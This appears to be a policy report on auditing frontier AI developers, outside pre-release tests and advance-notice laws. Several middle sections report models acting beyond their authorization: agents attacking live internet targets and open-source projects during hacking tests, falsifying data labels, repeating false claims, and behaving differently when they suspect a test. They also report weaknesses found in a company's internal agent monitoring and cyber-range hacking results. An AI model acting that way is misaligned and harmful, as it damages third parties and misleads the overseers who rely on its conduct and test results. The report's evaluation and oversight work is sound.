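| Level | Work and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model; some internal documents | Most of what the company says | Available |
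| AAL-2, moderate | Months; gray-box access; samples of logs; interviews across the company | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Expected by mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models; constant monitoring; power to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
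| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records; hardware checks; surprise inspections by separate teams | That well-studied cryptography is sound and nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

Suppose OpenAI states that no employee used Astra as a coding agent before the model passed its alignment tests. At AAL-1, an auditor would mostly rely on that statement and supporting documents. At AAL-2, the auditor would check it against a sample of logs and question the staff. At AAL-3, the auditor would have watched the logs throughout the period. At AAL-4, the auditor would also have evidence that nobody had altered the logs or run the model on undeclared hardware.

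AAL-1 audits already exist. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the earliest, and estimate that an audit at this level costs $300,000 to $600,000. They recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by now, but prominent tests still look more like AAL-1. METR's test of Opus 5.5 and Apollo's test of Astra took days, while AAL-2 requires months.

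AAL-3 and AAL-4 might cost several million dollars a year, which is small compared with a frontier developer's budget. The main obstacles are technical and organizational. The dates in the table are based on the assumption that significant investment begins soon.

Auditors have difficulty proving that a developer has shown them everything. They can look for secret training runs by accounting for the company's computing power. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, and an auditor can match 90% of their work to known projects. The unmatched 10% could amount to about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in a month, a quarter of the 10^26 threshold in American rules. Better accounting would shrink this gap, but some dangerous acts use almost no computing power, such as switching off a filter or carrying the weights out of a building on a USB stick. For these, Brundage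 and colleagues suggest rewarding whistleblowers.

Another obstacle is that the records most likely to convince a skeptic are often the ones a company most needs to protect. Arms inspectors face the same difficulty. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, could help because they let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing anything else. They are still too slow to use at scale.

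Auditors would also need to notice changes as they happen. A simple approach is to place auditors inside the company, as American regulators do at large banks and nuclear plants. Developers' chief executives have agreed to host embedded evaluators, which could be a start if the companies let them see enough. A more technical option is a data diode, a device that lets information flow in only one direction. It could send a few agreed measurements out of a data center without letting anyone send commands in through the same link.

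### When a result expires

Anthropic's wider safety margin against jailbreaks for Opus 5.5 was temporary, so an outside evaluator who tested the model's filters in September would have to test them again after the margin changed. Otherwise, people might rely on test results for safeguards that no longer exist.

Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, including the model version and the safeguards. A material change would suspend or downgrade the result until an auditor had reviewed it. They suggest checking slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, reviewing each major release or incident when it occurs, and monitoring the public product automatically and continuously.

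"Material change" has no agreed definition. If every adjustment to a filter required a new audit, auditors would have little time for other work, and developers might put off useful repairs. If only a new model required one, a developer could give an existing model far more powerful tools without any review. A fixed expiry date would be simpler to enforce, but if a change made the audit's result false before then, people would keep relying on it until it expired.

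Auditors also need to detect changes a developer doesn't report. At AAL-2, they would build a statistical signature from the tested model's answers and compare it with answers from the public product. The comparison may reveal a change to the weights, but researchers have done little work on whether it would reveal a new system prompt or filter.

### Keeping secrets on both sides

Developers want to keep their models and methods secret, but evaluators also need to keep their tests secret, because a developer that sees the questions in advance could train its model to answer them well without making it any safer. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on an evaluator's questions without permission. To check whether a model was trained on their tests, evaluators can include distinctive text in them and later see whether the model has learned it.

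Many of the available precautions are ordinary. Evaluators can sign confidentiality agreements, use monitored computers, or read the most sensitive documents in a guarded room. The developer can give them temporary accounts that open only the files they need, and record what they do. Companies considering a merger use "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. Splitting an audit in a similar way would limit what any one person could leak, although the lead auditor would still need enough information to see how the parts fit together.

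A secure enclave protects both the evaluator and the developer. It is a sealed part of a computer that runs a program without letting the machine's owner see the data inside. The evaluator's questions can be run on the developer's model there, and only the agreed results come out. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has tested this approach with Anthropic and AISI on Nvidia's H100 chips. So far it has worked only with small models that are not in commercial use, and Charnock and colleagues note that all parties have to be online at the same time.

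Other pilots followed in 2026. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark in which the secure computation itself took just over a minute. It quotes three Google DeepMind researchers who wrote that, in one arrangement, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." They expected this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments.

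ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) reports that NIST began offering voluntary tests in July, using hidden data in a sealed environment. The first three tasks involve analyzing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. These tests may show that NIST can keep test data away from developers, but testing a model's hacking ability would require a sealed environment that could also run an agent for days.

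## What outside testing before release has found

In 2026 AISI, Apollo Research and METR published detailed results on several models from OpenAI and Anthropic. One result confirmed OpenAI's alarming view of its own models, and others cast doubt on reassuring claims. The published accounts do not show that any of these results delayed a release.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and held it back from general release because it considered the model too powerful. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, AISI got early access to check whether the model was a large step up in hacking ability. AISI had tested models' hacking skills since 2023, so it could compare this model with earlier ones.

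Some of the tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden data. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

AISI also tested models on cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to plan an attack and carry it out over many consecutive steps. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

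These scores could understate or overstate how well the model would do in real attacks. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving as it approached that limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised the score. But the simulated network had no defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

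A month later, AISI tested a newer version. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. The rise from three to six is only weak evidence that the newer version is more capable, because two equally capable versions would produce a gap at least that large in the newer one's favor nearly one time in five. The newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. No model had finished that range before.

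AISI's April report doesn't mention any changes that Anthropic made because of the tests. Anthropic was already withholding the model from the general public, so the tests mainly gave other people a reason to believe its explanation for doing so.

### GPT-6 Astra outside its instructions

AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra arose from a problem with hacking tests. In 122 attempts at two challenges between July 25 and 28, AI agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times, according to an AISI finding quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. AISI said the agents' attempts against real people and organizations failed and that it knew of no harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) identifies the models as Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

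AISI tested whether Astra would do the same in an environment where other language models simulated the internet. It gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise that earlier attempts had failed to solve, with internet access that appeared to be on by accident. AISI then counted how often Astra attacked open-source software projects outside the exercise.

OpenAI included the first results in Astra's system card. Astra attacked outside projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research without being told to.

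AISI published a fuller report 25 days after the model's release, on September 28. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had completed such attacks in 6.3% of runs. On the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, plainer instructions cut Astra's rate from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The 29.2% and the system card's 12% may be based on different scenarios or counting methods, so the gap does not show that Astra got worse.

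The comparison with Sol is the most useful part because OpenAI's launch summary described Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope. OpenAI had replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks and found 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. OpenAI's and AISI's findings could both be correct, since an ordinary coding task puts less pressure on a model than a hacking exercise it can't solve. But a security company deciding whether to use Astra would learn more from AISI's result, including that it should spell out which systems are off limits.

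AISI could not tell how much Astra's behaviour depended on its having noticed the simulation. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly believes are fake, the results are weak evidence of how it would treat real ones. However, models from other developers have wrongly described real systems as simulated before acting against them, so Astra's stated belief that its targets were fake offers little reassurance.

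Apollo Research had the same difficulty during its three days with Astra. It used six test environments to look for deception and sabotage. In one, a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol.

That looks like a very large improvement, but Apollo could easily have missed the remaining cases with fewer runs. If it had run Astra only 100 times, as it did Sol, it would have had an 84% chance of finding no falsified labels. In some follow-up conversations, Astra also repeated false claims to a person or failed to correct those claims.

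But Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that, because Astra showed so much awareness of testing and there was so little time, the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. OpenAI included this warning in the system card, but its account of the AISI and Apollo tests doesn't mention any changes to the model as a result.

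### The Zero Energy network

AISI's hardest cyber range so far, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI planted a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both models broke into the network without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated fault cut short its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

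*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, before its release. The model's best run took the five hours in the headline and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, which implies, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% on this particular test network.

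Real networks differ from this one in ways that matter. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the main caveats:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to public use.
- Automated security controls were running, but no security team was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but they effectively started as an attacker who already had a foothold.
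- The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users. That left fewer ways in, but also less to search.

AISI will test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range. It calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" because a model that always succeeds has not reached the limit of its ability.

Other tests include challenges that GPT-6 Astra could not solve. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" ones, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top tier, "Elite". These results are a useful correction for anyone who might conclude from AISI's report alone that GPT-6 Astra could break into anything.

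AISI concluded that its results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. The results are most relevant to the criterion about new attacks on hardened targets. A test on one simulated network can't show that a model meets the other criterion, which concerns unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems. The setup error weakens the evidence a little, since a hardened network is easier to take over from inside.

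OpenAI might have had a reason to exaggerate, because a reputation for unmatched hacking skill could attract security companies as customers. AISI's confirmation makes it much harder to dismiss the rating as marketing. But OpenAI had already chosen its highest rating, so the agreement is weak evidence about whether AISI would catch a developer that rated a dangerous model too low, or how that developer would respond.

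### Flaws in safeguards

Outside testers have also found weaknesses that developers then fixed. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the four private firms looking for jailbreaks took part in a wider testing effort that included OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI reports that it fixed flaws found in this effort and checked that jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing no longer worked on Astra.

Before the launch, OpenAI wrote that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's set of jailbreaks for hacking help, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Outside firms deserve only part of the credit for the higher rate, because OpenAI had also adopted new training techniques. Its launch summary does not separate the flaws that outside firms found from those its staff found, so a reader can't tell which flaws would have gone unfixed without the firms.

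More is public about a test of Anthropic's internal monitoring, the system that watches what AI agents do inside the company. METR (2026) reported in March that the test had found several new vulnerabilities and that Anthropic had since patched some of them. None of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. The fixes were not pre-release changes, because Claude Opus 4.6, the subject of that report, was already public. They could still protect the company when it uses later models internally.

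### METR's reviews of risk reports

An outsider can check a developer's reasoning without running the model. METR did this in October 2025 when it reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that its summer models posed no significant risk of sabotage. METR agreed with the report's overall assessment, and its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic shared drafts both with and without redactions.

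METR (2026) was more critical of the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6. It again had the unredacted version and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". But it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments.

METR's main disagreement was over Anthropic's alignment tests, in which Opus 4.6 might have behaved better because it recognized them as tests. METR also knew of minor misbehavior that the tests had missed, and suspected there might be more. It recommended that Anthropic investigate both test awareness and reasoning that hides a model's intentions.

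METR also admitted that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer with the same documents before launch could not have had that evidence, and so would have had a weaker case for the same conclusion.

The review led Anthropic to revise its report, though long after the model's release. Anthropic sent METR the revised version on March 3, and METR expected the public version to be updated to match.

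In May, METR (2026) reviewed another part of Anthropic's February report, on the risk that Opus 4.6 could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. In its updated review, METR objected to Anthropic's use of a survey, because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

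By then the conclusion had limited use because it covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and Anthropic had announced the stronger Mythos Preview a month earlier. Carefully reviewing a written argument can take longer than the gap between one model and the next. Reviewers could save time by agreeing on the argument's structure in advance, then checking only the parts that changed for each new model.

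### Did the tests change any releases?

| Test or review | When the evaluator did the work | When the public got the results | Known response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI on Claude Mythos Preview | With early access | April 2026 | AISI reports none |
| AISI on GPT-6 Astra's attacks outside its instructions | Before release | On release day, with more 25 days later | None mentioned with the results |
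| Apollo on GPT-6 Astra | Before release, over a three-day period | On release day | None mentioned with the results |
| AISI on GPT-6.2 Astra | November 10–13, before release | December 1, after release | Tighter safeguards at launch, but the cause is unclear |
| METR on the Opus 4.6 sabotage report | After release | March 2026 | Anthropic revised the report |

Of the releases covered here, GPT-6.2 Astra comes closest to being changed by an outside test. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that AISI had tested a pre-deployment version and that the company then launched the model with tighter safeguards on riskier hacking help. OpenAI also more closely vetted people who wanted broader access.

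The order of events does not prove that AISI caused the change. OpenAI published the system card on November 17, four days after the tests ended, but it had already restricted GPT-6 Astra's most advanced hacking abilities in September. It may have planned similar limits for the new model before AISI tested it. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing its release plan from November 9, the day before AISI started, alongside the plan it carried out.

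The long delay to GPT-6 Astra in the summer is easier to explain, because it followed the Hugging Face attack and a judgment by OpenAI's own staff that Astra might have reached the Critical level. An outside evaluator confirmed that judgment only in December. On this evidence, the developer's own findings have influenced the timing of releases more than outsiders' findings have.

Five cases are too few to estimate how often outside tests change releases. A developer that knows AISI will soon attack its safeguards has a reason to fix the obvious weaknesses first, and these cases would miss that likely benefit because the fixes wouldn't appear in AISI's results. The developer could also train the model to do well on tests like AISI's. To find out which happens more often, researchers would need to compare versions of the model from before and after the developer learned that a test was coming.

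### Results that never became public

Published results are probably not typical of all outside tests. Suppose evaluators test ten models and find serious problems in four. If developers allow publication of all six clean results but only one of the bad ones, readers will see one bad result in seven and put the rate of serious problems at 14%, although the true rate is 40%.

The bias could also run the other way. Alarming findings about a model's abilities may be easier to publish than findings about a broken safeguard, because hacking results attract attention and a developer might welcome a report that its model is frighteningly capable.

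METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring shows how much detail can stay private even when an evaluator announces its work. METR wrote a 26-page report for Anthropic, and only some METR staff received a redacted version. The public knows that there were "several" vulnerabilities and that Anthropic patched "some", but not what proportion was patched.

Keeping a flaw secret is sensible while an attacker could still use it, but harder to justify once the developer has fixed it. METR could publish the number of vulnerabilities, how serious they were and how many remained unfixed after a set period, without explaining how any of them worked. It has said it is looking for ways to include more detailed lessons in future reports.

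Unpublished tests matter most when people compare developers. AISI has reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, although it expects to test other companies' models on the range. Until it does, a bank deciding how urgently to strengthen its network can't tell whether this danger comes from one company's models or from several companies' models.

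## What an advance notice must specify: trigger, timing, content and consequence

Outside evaluators often get only days with a model before its release, and governments mostly hear about a model when its developer chooses to tell them. A law requiring this notice would have to specify what triggers it, when it is due, who receives it, what it contains and what the recipient may do in response. These choices depend on one another. For example, a power to delay dangerous releases is useless if a dangerous model doesn't trigger a notice.

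### Training compute

Training compute is the usual trigger in American rules, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, because it has to set aside the chips. The figure also involves little judgment, and an auditor can check it against the developer's computing records.

The best evidence against relying on compute alone is that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

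Kaplan's count includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to a clarification by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, relayed on LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Developers spend heavily on this later stage too, so a count of pretraining alone would mean less.

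The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill that would license private verifiers, counts compute in much the same way, adding any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to the original training run. Most of 2026's Claude models would therefore fall outside its definition of a frontier model. The definition also doesn't mention the compute a developer spends on earlier experiments, or on a larger model whose answers it uses to train a smaller one.

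Kaplan said "most", so there may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to the LessWrong post, argued that the largest models, Fable and Mythos, may well have used more than 10^26 operations. If this guess is right, the threshold would have covered Anthropic's strongest models and missed some of the cheaper ones. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the number of operations used for each model.

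The problem will probably grow. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports Kaplan's view that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26 operations. Compute would still matter, but more of it would go into experiments and synthetic data.

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. President Biden's order set its threshold at 10^26 operations in October 2023. At that rate, a developer could match a model that had just reached the threshold then with about 1.7 × 10^25 operations a year later, 2.8 × 10^24 after two years and 4.6 × 10^23 after three, which is less than half a percent of the original compute.

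Epoch AI explains that estimates like this combine the trend in models' abilities with data on how much compute they used. McCandlish says that outsiders have often overestimated the compute behind Claude. If they overestimated it more for recent models than for older ones, efficiency has improved faster than estimated.

Lowering the threshold would help for a while. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has been calling for a threshold of 10^25 operations since June 2026. That would offset about 15 months of efficiency gains at the sixfold rate. But a lower threshold would cover more models that are well behind the frontier, because a company with outdated methods can use 10^25 operations to train a mediocre model. The FRONTIER Act would let regulators adjust its threshold for advances in efficiency, but only upward, so Congress would have to pass another law to lower it.

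### Pretraining loss and measured capability

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and is higher when the model gives a lower probability to the words that actually come next. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so a limit based on loss could trigger a notice earlier than a test of the finished model could.

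However, loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

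If a law had required notice for any model with a loss below 0.89, OpenAI would have had to report GPT-4.5 but not o3, which was much more capable.

Loss is also easy to manipulate. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) observes that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z". Such a model would have a higher loss because it would predict ordinary text worse. Customers don't pay for low loss, so Kaplan expects that making it look worse would do developers little harm. Looking weak on a capability index, by contrast, would require them to sell a worse product or lie. Kaplan and Pachocki were discussing limits on development, though, and a developer has less reason to cheat if the only consequence is a confidential notice.

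Choosing the right level of loss in advance would also be hard. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. A regulator who set a threshold 0.05 below its early 2026 level would have expected OpenAI to take more than two years to reach it, but at the new rate it would have taken less than four months.

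A capability trigger avoids these problems because it depends on what a model can do, such as whether it can help someone make a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a simulated biological attack in which novices attempt the main steps, with or without a model's help. The developer would have to notify the government if the model raised the novices' success rate by more than a set amount.

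But a capability trigger depends on the same tests whose reliability is in doubt. Whether GPT-6 Astra passed the expert baseline in practical biology depended on how OpenAI counted refusals, so a developer that runs the test can influence whether it has to give notice, even without meaning to. Developers also can't test for a danger nobody has thought of.

Capability triggers also come late, because the developer must finish a version of the model before testing it, and a trial with novices can take months. By then, employees may already be using the model, and a thief may have had a chance to copy its weights.

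Drafters could reduce both problems by requiring notice when a developer *cannot rule out* a dangerous ability. Inconclusive tests would then lead to more notices instead of fewer. OpenAI used this standard in August when it announced that Astra might be at the Critical level.

### Spending, internal use and modification

A company's spending is easy to check in its accounts and changes more slowly than training methods. The FRONTIER Act defines a developer as "large" if, over the past 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For "very large" developers, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. But the bill applies these tests only to companies that have started training a model using more than 10^26 operations. A company that spent $10 billion on AI while keeping every model below that threshold would have no obligations under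 the bill.

If the law used spending instead of compute to decide which developers it covers, it would include such a company. It would still need a second trigger to identify which models matter, since large developers also train many small, harmless ones. It would also miss a small company that found a much cheaper way to build a powerful model.

Internal use is the best trigger for a notice meant to address dangers that arise before release. As of early December 2026, Anthropic's strongest public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4 on the company's capability index. An unreleased model from September scored 181.8, and one from November, the strongest in use inside the company, scored 186.3. The November model's 6.9-point lead over Fable 5.2 is larger than the 4.7-point improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. A rule triggered only by public release would not yet have required Anthropic to report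 either unreleased model.

Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state's new law did not apply to a serious incident before release, the attack by OpenAI's models. OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, then asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

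"Internal use" needs a careful definition, because a developer has to run a model to test it. OpenAI let a restricted group use Astra before employees could use it widely as a coding agent. A law could make the same distinction and require notice before the wider use begins.

The FRONTIER Act would instead require large developers to summarize the risks of internal use every three months, unless they agreed on another schedule with the government. Anthropic's chart shows new internal models in August, September and November, so one quarterly summary could cover two or three models that employees had already been using for weeks.

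A major modification can matter as much as a new model. The bill's examples include releasing a model's weights, adding a feature and letting customers fine-tune the model. But a change counts as substantial only if it "necessitates" a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and the bill leaves the criteria to regulators. Until they write those criteria, a developer could avoid giving notice by deciding that the change didn't need a new assessment.

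| Trigger | When the developer knows | What it can miss | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Efficient models | Train a small model on a larger one's answers |
| Pretraining loss | After the first stage of training | Gains from reinforcement learning | Make predictions worse in ways customers won't notice |
| Measured capability | After testing a version of the model | Abilities nobody tests | Put little effort into elicitation |
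| Company spending | Before training | Small companies with cheap methods | Move spending to another company |
| Internal use | Before employees get the model | Accidents during testing | Describe ordinary use as testing |
| Major modification | Before the change | Many small changes that add up | Split one large change into several |

No single trigger covers all of these cases. A reasonable combination would cover companies that pass either a spending or a compute threshold, and require them to give notice of each model that is clearly more capable than the last one they reported or that might have a listed dangerous ability. This would exclude most small models but could still cover powerful ones that didn't need large training runs.

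### When the notice is due

An earlier notice lets the recipient prevent more, but the developer has less to report.

| Notice before | What the recipient could still prevent | What the developer can report |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Weak security around the new model, and unsafe tests of it | The planned size, purpose and safeguards |
| Internal use | Accidents on the company's network, and use of the model to speed up AI research | Early test results |
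| Partner access | Misuse by partners, or a poor choice of partners | Most test results and some of the safeguards |
| Public release | Misuse by the public, and any release of the weights | Nearly complete results and the final safeguards |

The attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing its models, so a notice before release would have come too late, and a notice before wide internal use might have too. A notice before training could have let the government ask how OpenAI would isolate its tests from the internet. But OpenAI couldn't have described the attack in advance, and officials would have needed enough expertise to think of that question.

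A notice before public release is still useful for other dangers. Even without the power to stop the release, officials could warn hospitals and banks about a model's hacking ability, or ask software companies to fix flaws before the public can use the model to find them.

With staged notices, regulators would not have to choose a single date. A developer could send a page or two before training, early results before wide internal use, and a full account before release. Each notice would update the last, so the developer wouldn't have to write three separate reports. A deadline that runs from a trigger, like the European Union's two-week limit, works well only if the trigger comes early enough.

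机器之心 reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a cooling-off period between finishing a new frontier model and using it internally for AI research. Evaluators could test the model during this period. A notice at the start would let a government join the testing before the developer used the model to help build its successor.

### Who receives the notice, and what it contains

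The notice could go both to a testing body such as CAISI, which can understand it but may have no power to act on it, and to a department with legal powers, which may lack people who can judge the evidence. One official could be responsible for replying, so that neither office assumes the other is dealing with it.

The FRONTIER Act would restrict access within the Commerce Department to staff with a specific need for the information, but it would also let state attorneys general opt in to receive the confidential reports. More states could then act if federal officials did nothing, though each additional recipient would make a leak of developers' secrets more likely.

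A useful notice gives the recipient enough detail to decide whether to look further. It should identify the exact version of the model and state the compute used to train it, including any later training. It should also give the test results and elicitation methods, the safeguards, the planned users and dates, and any serious incidents during development. Developers should list the tests they haven't finished, because otherwise an official can't tell whether a test missing from the notice is unfinished or had a reassuring result.

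A notice about internal use needs other information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. If the amount of research done by AI rose suddenly and oversight did not improve, officials would have good reason to ask questions.

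Officials would also need access to the model, or they would have to take the developer's results on trust. The notice could name an account that opens the day the government receives the notice. Otherwise, the two sides could spend a short waiting period negotiating access.

### Waiting periods for mergers and drug trials

American merger law shows how a government can delay companies' decisions without having to approve each one. Before the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, officials often learned of a merger after the companies had combined, and separating them could take years. Under the act, companies planning a deal above a certain size must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, and usually wait 30 days before completing it.

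The agencies can end the wait early, let it run out or make a "second request" for more information. A second request extends the wait until the companies have answered it, and normally for another 30 days after that. In recent years the agencies have made one for roughly 2% of reported deals. To stop a merger, they generally have to persuade a court. Most companies therefore face a short, predictable delay, and a political appointee can't easily block a deal alone.

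The threshold affects what companies do. In December 2000 Congress sharply raised the size at which a deal required notice, effective February 2001. The economist Thomas Wollmann found that investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero and that more competitors merged in deals of that size. AI developers might likewise build more models just below a compute threshold, especially if crossing it meant a long delay.

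Regulators have more power over drug trials. Before testing a new drug on people, a company must send the Food and Drug Administration the results of its laboratory and animal studies, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the trial. It may start the trial after 30 days unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". The agency can do this without going to court if the trial would expose participants to an unreasonable and significant risk. It can also do so if the company has supplied too little information to judge the risk, so a vague notice can delay the trial.

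The same company later needs permission to sell the drug. The law treats a small, supervised trial differently from sale to the public, and an AI law could similarly distinguish limited internal use from general release.

Frontier models would be harder to review in 30 days than most mergers or early drug trials, because the tests are less mature and reviewers have less experience. The voluntary American review also allows 30 days. That is 20 to 22 business days, about the minimum that Charnock and colleagues recommend for an outside evaluation, and it leaves no time for disputes about access. Any waiting period should start only when the developer has supplied a complete notice and a working version of the model.

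The government's power to intervene could depend on whether the release can be reversed. If customers use a model through the developer's servers, the developer can withdraw it, so a court could reasonably decide whether to block the release. Once the developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall every copy. In that case, an agency would need a power more like a clinical hold, with a quick appeal to a court.

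### Objections

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 three weeks apart. A 30-day wait would have delayed each model, but the waiting periods could have overlapped, so Anthropic could still have released as many models in a year. Developers may object that a month is a long delay in AI, but they could use the time to finish their paperwork and product tests.

The delay would still have drawbacks, particularly when a new model could help defenders repair software or doctors treat patients. Regulators could end the wait early for low-risk models, as they do for mergers. The delay would also hurt each developer less if its rivals had to wait too. In November Anthropic put off training its next frontier model for at least six weeks, so a developer can evidently tolerate a month's delay in some circumstances, although Anthropic chose to wait.

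Leaks are a more serious problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help other developers. A government office with similar evidence from every frontier company would be an attractive target for spies.

But the redactions applied to a public report, and METR had seen the evidence itself. A confidential notice could likewise include test results but omit training methods, and officials could read the most sensitive documents at the developer's offices. Some secrets also turn out to matter less than companies once thought. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki's admission that publishing the loss figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". OpenAI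 published them anyway because it considered shared safety measures more urgent.

Officials could also use early knowledge to help a favored company or punish a critic. They might approve one developer's model in three days and keep asking another for more documents. A law could limit this by setting the same deadline for everyone, allowing appeals, and requiring officials to give written reasons for any delay and publish how long each review took. These rules would not stop an official from privately pressuring a developer that wants a government contract. But keeping the present system would not remove the risk of favoritism either, since the White House pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 and the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models without any statute on advance notice.

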